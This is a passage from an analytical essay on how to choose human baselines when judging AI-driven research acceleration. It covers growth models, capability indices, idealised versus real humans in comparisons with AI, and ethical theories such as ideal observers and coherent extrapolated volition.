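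This is a generous view of what people would do without AI. If research effort grew by 4 per cent a year, it would be about 50 times larger after a century, although MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that its growth is ultimately limited by population growth, which is now about 1 per cent and falling. If research effort grew by only 1 per cent a year from now on, the same equation implies that technology would about double over the century instead of rising 3.5-fold, so AI could deliver "a century of progress" by achieving much less.

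To fit their century into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5 per cent a year. Because of duplication, ten times the research effort is not enough. Growth is proportional to R^0.75, so effort has to rise by a factor of:

10^(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 21.5

That jump produces tenfold speed only at first. Technology is now advancing ten times as fast, so ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. To keep up, effort has to grow by:

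2.4 × 12.5 ÷ 0.75 = 40 per cent a year

Growth of 40 per cent a year for ten years multiplies effort by about 29, and the initial jump brings the total increase to about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that without a sudden jump, effort would have to double every year, which is about a thousandfold increase in ten years. Human research effort growing by 4 per cent a year would rise by only about 50 per cent over the same period.

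They expect AI to supply the rest. They measure its research effort against a fixed baseline, human researchers without advanced AI, by estimating how many it would take to make the same contribution. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort first matches that of all human researchers, then grows fivefold a year for a decade. That is a ten-million-fold increase, which amounts to more than 300 years of progress under their equation.

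So far, the calculation assumes that thinking is all that research needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also try a version with physical work and equipment, P, alongside thinking, C:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If P does not grow, C has to grow more.

| | Thinking only | With physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in thinking | 21.5-fold | 80-fold |
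| Growth needed afterwards | 40% a year | 57% a year |
| Total increase after ten years | About 620-fold | About 7,400-fold |

Physical limits make the initial jump 3.73 times as large and the later growth 43 per cent faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold total increase, still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

The result depends heavily on the formula, which allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of experiments. That seems wrong for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI-written code and human effort substitute for each other much less easily, with an elasticity of 0.25. If thinking and experiments combined in the same way, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, research effort would be:

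[0.7 × C^(−3) + 0.3 × P^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If the elasticity is 0.25 and P is fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only 49 per cent and the growth rate of technology by 35 per cent. Nobody has measured this elasticity for research as a whole, so 0.25 is only an illustration. But whether AI speeds up technology tenfold or by about a third could depend on the true value.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a stricter limit in software. If programmers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and the two are useful only in fixed proportions, then faster coding can at most double output.

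MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a less favourable model, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which researchers first do the work they can split up and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must run one after another. In this model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort still raises growth more than tenfold, from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. But the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once that is included.

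Their main reply is that P would not stay fixed. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and automate them, and AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations and reanalyse old data. This is convincing for the long run, since people will work to remove a limit that costs them enough money, but less so for a single decade, because new factories and power stations take years to build.

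Fast fields may not make up for slow ones in the average either, because fast progress can shrink an industry's share of the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote. American agriculture once employed much of the workforce and now accounts for less than 1 per cent of GDP, because farmers became much more productive while demand for food grew slowly. If AI made mathematics and software extremely cheap, those fields might also count for less in the average, which is the index-number problem again.

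### Whether AI itself is speeding up

The forecast also depends on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures in an April 2026 test. It fitted each candidate curve to early results, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process.

Two straight lines fit the data on those three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later estimated that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, compared with 6 for other models.

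The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers also changed their training methods and began using more computation per answer at about that time. Part of the acceleration might come from the tests. Evaluators introduced many new ones for mathematics and multi-step reasoning in the same period, and these may distinguish between reasoning models more finely than older tests did.

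The acceleration may not extend to other abilities either. The three measures that show it rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and shows no acceleration. But it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might not show an acceleration even if one occurred.

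AI's rate of improvement and humanity's rate of discovery are measured in different units, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how many times faster AI is. With 14 points a year for AI and, say, 7 major discoveries a year for a human field, the ratio is 2 points per discovery. That number depends on the scale used for the points. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If it had chosen 13 and 15 instead, the same progress would be 1.4 points a year and the ratio would be 0.2.

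Comparing two rates on the same index avoids this problem, since 14 is 2.3 times 6 whatever the size of a point. But it still assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows where that assumption comes from. It estimates a model's ability θ from the probability of a correct answer to a question of difficulty b:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

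Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, raising the success rate from 27 to 50 per cent takes one unit of ability, and so does raising it from 73 to 88 per cent. But a mathematician might find one of these gains far more useful than the other, and a company that needs 99.9 per cent reliability might find neither useful.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, has a more natural unit because it measures length by how long people take. But a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an expert ten minutes, so the result depends on who is timed and what tools they use. A model whose time horizon doubles can complete longer tasks, but it does not necessarily make twice as many discoveries.

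A valid comparison measures the same kind of output with and without AI, such as problems solved per year from one fixed list. METR's counts of software flaws come closer to this than any capability index, because a flaw in Firefox counts the same whether a person or a model finds it.

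## Humans as they are and humans as they could be

The baselines so far describe real people with the tools they had. We can also compare AI, or humanity's own record, with idealised humans, who lack some of the limits of real ones. They might never get tired, or might live in a society that educates every gifted child. How high this baseline is depends on which limits we remove.

### Six things to idealise

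We can idealise people's time, information, freedom from error, motivation, cooperation and values. The first five affect how often people get the right answer. As an example with invented figures, suppose doctors see patients who all have the same serious disease, and diagnose it correctly only if five things go right.

| Limit | What has to go right | Chance today | Correct diagnoses without this limit |
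|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The appointment is long enough for the right questions | 80% | 73% |
| Information | The doctor has the patient's earlier test results | 90% | 65% |
| Error | The doctor does not misread or forget anything | 95% | 62% |
| Motivation | The doctor follows up a borderline result | 95% | 62% |
| Cooperation | A colleague who knows the disease gives a second opinion | 90% | 65% |

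If the five limits are independent, doctors today are right 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 58 per cent, of the time. Removing all five raises this to 100 per cent. An AI system that is right 70 per cent of the time would do better than today's doctors and better than doctors with complete records, but worse than doctors with enough time.

Values work differently, because they affect what a doctor does with a diagnosis. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy for a patient who has the disease with probability p. If missing the disease does harm M and an unnecessary biopsy does harm U, the doctor should order one when:

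p > U ÷ (U + M)

If missing the disease is nine times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor who considers only the patient should order a biopsy when the chance of disease is above 10 per cent. A doctor who also fears being sued might treat a missed disease as 49 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 2 per cent. The two doctors would disagree about whether to biopsy a patient with a 5 per cent chance of disease, even if they are equally good at estimating that chance.

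### Real people in tests, ideal people in debates

AI evaluations usually compare models with actual people. But Collins (2024) points out in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* that when people debate whether AI should replace human judgement, they often imagine an ideal human. For example, they picture an excellent doctor with a kind bedside manner rather than the range of doctors patients meet.

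His example is a 2023 study in which Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the doctors'. They rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors'.

Collins was struck by how short and curt the doctors' answers were. They averaged 52 words, against 211 for ChatGPT's. One doctor told a person worried about cancer to stop googling. Doctors answering strangers online probably have less time and less reason to be thorough than they do in a clinic, so the study is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would compare with a patient's own doctor. But it shows how an AI system can beat real people without being very good.

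The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the opposite mistake "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that critics examine the performance of AI systems closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the humans used for comparison. Both mistakes can occur in the same debate. For example, a company may advertise that its product beat hurried volunteers, while critics compare the product with a doctor better than any real one.

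### The argument for people as they are

The case for using current humans as the baseline has two premises:

1. A decision is a choice between available options.
2. Idealised humans are not available.

It follows that a comparison with idealised humans should not settle a decision, such as whether a hospital should use AI for diagnosis.

The economist Harold Demsetz made a similar argument about institutions in 1969, in response to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that governments or other non-profit bodies should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that the failings of firms alone don't show whether governments would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then gives the prize to the other without seeing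 them skate.

Demsetz called comparing real institutions with an ideal the "nirvana approach", and thought it encouraged three fallacies. The first is assuming that the alternative is better without examining it, and the second is ignoring what an improvement would cost. The third, the "people could be different" fallacy, is calling an arrangement inefficient because it would work better if people behaved better. For example, people with insurance tend to take less care, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Demsetz regarded this lack of care as a cost like any other. Mining companies are likewise not considered inefficient for leaving iron ore in the ground when it is too expensive to dig up.

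The first premise is true of decisions, but we also use baselines for other purposes, such as estimating how much people could still improve. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz accepts one such use, allowing an ideal to serve as a standard provided that we measure every practical alternative against it. In the diagnosis example, the AI system falls 30 points short of perfection and today's doctors fall 42 points short. The ideal doesn't change which is better, but the hospital can use it to see how much room for improvement remains.

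The second premise is true of perfect doctors but false of moderately better ones, because a hospital can give its doctors longer appointments by hiring more of them. In the example, doctors with enough time would be right in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for the AI system. The hospital then has at least three options, and the cheapest may not be the best. If it compares only today's doctors with the AI system, it leaves out an option it could choose.

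Demsetz was right that such improvements have costs. But we can't assume that an improvement costs more than it is worth just because nobody has made it. The Fraser Institute comes close to assuming this when it calls the absence of many financial contracts a market success, arguing that markets eliminate whatever costs more than its value. Demsetz had only assumed for the sake of argument that those contracts would cost too much. A hospital might have short appointments because managers have compared the costs and benefits, or because nobody has reviewed the schedule in twenty years.

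### The argument for people as they could be

The case for idealised humans also has two premises:

1. People's present performance partly reflects accidents, such as fatigue, poor incentives and wasted talent.
2. A measure of what humans can do should not depend on accidents.

It follows that the baseline should describe people without these handicaps.

The first premise is clearly true, but it can be hard to say what counts as an accident. A doctor's exhaustion after a 24-hour shift is due to the hospital's schedule, but the need to sleep is part of human biology, so a baseline without it would no longer describe humans.

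Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the correct form, so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks competence.

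Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by changing the test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall but have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts may be unsuited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

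Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. In one study he describes, image-recognition programs had labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People seemed unlikely to make this mistake, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. The researchers made the comparison fairer by giving people one of the machine's limits, without idealising them.

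Other differences remained after such adjustments. People needed six examples to learn one task that involved judging whether two shapes were the same, while the best program tested in 2018 was still close to guessing after a million. Those programs are long out of date, but we can still adjust comparisons in the same way. If we excuse human errors caused by tiredness, we should also excuse errors that an AI system makes because its software deletes its notes between moves.

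The distinction supports only some of the six idealisations. Removing slips, distractions and time pressure lets people express the competence they already have. Giving a doctor knowledge that no doctor yet has, or making the doctor more intelligent, changes the competence itself.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what we want to know. A patient wants to know how well the doctor will do today, tired or not, so the relevant measure is performance. Someone estimating what humanity could achieve over the next fifty years has more reason to set accidents aside, since people may correct many of them in that time.

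### Wasted talent

Wasted talent is a useful case because economists can estimate its effect on a whole society. According to Charles Jones, the world had more than 7 billion people in 2021 but apparently fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. The United States, Western Europe and Japan have only about a seventh of the world's population, and many people elsewhere who could have become outstanding researchers never had the education or opportunity.

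Jones calls the search for this missing talent "finding new Einsteins", and suggests that the number of researchers could rise three- or sevenfold as poorer countries develop. In his model, long-run output per person is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, which he takes to be one-third:

- three times as many researchers: 3^(1/3) = 1.44 times the output per person
- seven times as many researchers: 7^(1/3) = 1.91 times the output per person.

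If half of this gain arrived within a century, output per person would be 22 to 46 per cent higher than otherwise. That is an extra 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

Rich countries also waste talent. Jones cites research by Brouillette, who found that women made up less than 3 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 per cent in 2016. Brouillette estimated that removing the barriers behind this could raise annual American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century. Other research found that children are more likely to become inventors if they grow up around invention. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this exposure than other children with the same mathematics scores. We can't add these estimates together, because a sevenfold increase in the world's researchers would probably include many of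 the same people.

This idealisation is modest because it only extends to more people the opportunities that some already have, without giving anyone a better brain. The estimates are still uncertain because they depend on the new researchers being as productive as the present ones and on one-third being the right power.

The result also depends on whether the baseline is a rate or a level. If the number of researchers rose sevenfold overnight and nobody duplicated anyone else's work, technology would at first advance seven times as fast. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find, and in the long run people would be 1.91 times as rich as otherwise, with the same growth rate as before. A society that started using all its talent would therefore progress much faster than ours just after the change, but the difference in speed would be much smaller a century later.

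Some apparently ordinary baselines assume more than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress without AI relies on a 50-fold increase in research effort, which would require roughly 500 million researchers if it all came from hiring. Even Jones's sevenfold increase would provide only about 70 million.

### What people should aim at

The idealised humans discussed so far have the same goals as real ones but are better at reaching them. Philosophers also imagine idealised humans to decide which goals are worth having. That decision affects any count of solved problems, because we weight each problem by how much solving it matters.

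Roderick Firth proposed an ideal-observer theory of ethics in 1952. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. On this theory, an act is right if such an observer would approve of it.

Ideal-adviser theories use a similar figure to define what is good for one particular person. Rosati (1995) traces them from Henry Sidgwick to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. In Railton's version, something is good for you if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want you to want it in your present situation. He asks what the ideal self would want for the real one, rather than for itself, because the two have different needs. Your ideal self might want to spend the afternoon on a mathematical problem you couldn't understand, but wouldn't necessarily advise you to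 do the same.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limits these theories remove help shape how we value things. For example, someone who has never left a small village may enjoy its festivals in a way that someone who remembers living a thousand other lives cannot. An adviser who knows all those lives may be unable to appreciate the village as the villager does, but would no longer be fully informed after forgetting them.

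Rosati made two main objections. The first is that a fully informed version of you might be so different from you that you have no reason to accept their advice. This objection assumes that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The second is that no single person could fully appreciate every possible life, because appreciating some lives takes traits that make it impossible to appreciate others.

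These objections are serious for a theory that defines a person's good by what a fully informed self would want, but much less serious for the ordinary habit of asking what we would want if we knew a little more. A person choosing between two jobs can benefit from spending a week in each, even if nobody could experience every possible career.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this approach from one person to all of humanity. He asked what goal people should give an AI powerful enough to shape the future. He didn't trust its programmers, or anyone else, to write down the right moral principles. He suggested that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed together for longer. The AI should then act where these wishes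 agree.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would not just hand him the empty box. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's improved wishes would not include the murder.

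Yudkowsky names three things that can make such improved wishes less reliable:

- Spread is how unpredictable they are. Fred might end up wanting any of several things.
- Muddle is how far they contradict one another. Fred might want a banana only when he doesn't have one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now.

In this scheme, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards one future than to prevent something people would regret. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building these rules into the AI from the start, because the need for compromise might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. Two days after writing the essay, he called it obsolete, though he thought the text was still roughly right.

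### Why better judgement is different from better skill

When we imagine a faster or more accurate doctor, we can define "better" without asking the doctor. The patient either has the disease or does not, and a better doctor is right more often. In principle, we could check the diagnoses with an autopsy.

No such check exists for the ideal judgements in Firth's and Railton's theories, because those judgements define the right answer. Suppose one way of improving Fred leaves him devoted to his family, while another leaves him devoted to strangers. We cannot check either version against an independent record of what is good for Fred, because the theory was supposed to supply that record. We can only ask which way of improving him we trust more, and our answer already depends on our values.

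A comparison between AI and idealised humans should therefore distinguish idealised skill from idealised wisdom. An AI system could be more skilful than any idealised doctor and still order biopsies that a wise doctor would not. A wiser society might solve fewer problems than ours because it judged many of them not worth solving.

### No obvious place to stop

Once we start to remove limits, it is hard to say when to stop. If we allow a doctor 30 minutes for each patient, we could also allow a day or a year. "Complete information" could mean all the patient's records, everything known to medicine, or every fact in the world. A doctor who knew every fact in the world would already know the diagnosis, because it is one of those facts, so the baseline would be 100 per cent by definition.

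The same happens in mathematics. A person with unlimited time who never made mistakes could eventually prove every theorem that has a proof, by going through every possible string of symbols in order and checking whether it was a valid proof. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^34 strings that are 20 symbols long, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 300 million billion years. Somewhere between a real mathematician and this imaginary one, the baseline stops measuring human ability.

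The credit each improvement gets can also depend on the order of the improvements. In the diagnosis example, a second opinion raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points if it is the first improvement and by 10 points if it is the last, though the total gain is the same either way.

With values, the order in which someone hears new principles can change which ones they end up holding. Suppose they accept a new principle only if it fits with those they already hold, and two attractive principles contradict each other. Whichever one they hear first will rule out the other. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different ways of starting his procedure might lead to different but equally self-consistent end points. He also thought they might all lead to much the same place, and nobody knows which is true.

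The most practical difficulty with idealised humans is that researchers can't test them, as they can ordinary adults or committees of experts. Any score for idealised humans is therefore an estimate, and someone who wants AI to look weak can always raise it by imagining slightly better people.

### Limited idealisations

The best reply is that we can remove or loosen only some limits, state what we changed and by how much, and keep everything else as it is. For diagnosis, the baseline might be doctors now in practice, with 30 minutes per patient instead of 15, complete records and one second opinion. Their medical knowledge, values and need for sleep would stay the same.

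Researchers could then test this baseline by giving those conditions to randomly chosen clinics. They should test the changes together as well as separately, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. For example, doctors who get complete records but no extra time may not be able to read them. The trial would measure how real people perform in better conditions, and a hospital could learn from it how much it could gain without AI.

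This reply handles time, information, error, motivation and cooperation well. The stopping point is still a choice, but readers can see it and ask for a different one. The reply also makes it harder to raise the standard after an AI system has met it.

The reply works less well for values, because nobody can run a trial to find out which values are better. Limiting how far we idealise people can still help. Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should act only on wishes the friend would readily accept once they were explained. Fred would agree at once that he wanted box B, but he might never accept the views of a Fred who had studied philosophy for ten thousand years. Idealising people only a short way gives less guidance about the far future, but real people can at least check the result by saying whether they agree.

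### Problems that better people would not have

Idealising people in any of these ways also removes some of the problems they face. If people cooperated perfectly, for example, they would have no use for missile defences and little need for passwords or fraud detection.

| What improves | Problems that would shrink or disappear |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | Arms races, fraud, theft and deliberate attacks on software |
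| Motivation | Supervising workers, and insuring people who then take less care |
| Freedom from error | Proofreading, and much of the work of testing software |
| Information | Most research, if people already know the answers |
| Values | Problems that people would no longer want to solve |

Counting solved problems can make the better society look worse. Suppose a real society faces 100 problems, of which 60 come from nature, such as diseases and droughts, and 40 come from conflict. In a decade it solves 30 of the natural problems and 20 of the others, for a total of 50. A society whose members cooperate perfectly faces only the 60 natural problems. Its people don't have to spend time on weapons or fraud, so they solve 45 problems in the same time.

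| | Real society | Cooperative society |
|---|---|---|
| Problems faced | 100 | 60 |
| Problems solved | 50 | 45 |
| Natural problems solved | 30 | 45 |
| Problems left unsolved | 50 | 15 |

The cooperative society solves fewer problems in total but 50% more of the problems that both societies share. It is better to compare the two societies on a fixed list of problems that both have, and to assess separately how safe their people are, than to credit the cooperative society for every conflict it avoided, since we could imagine any number of conflicts. Solving most security problems matters only as a means to safety, so a society that is safe without solving them has lost nothing.

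Better cooperation would not remove every dispute. Two well-meaning groups may still need the same river, or disagree about whether to protect a forest or build houses. It would not remove every software flaw either, because some flaws crash programs even when nobody attacks them. But the sharpest acceleration METR found in August 2026 was in finding flaws that attackers can exploit, and much of that work would be unnecessary in a society without attackers. When the real society solves problems faster, part of the increase can therefore come from solving problems that people who cooperated better would not have.
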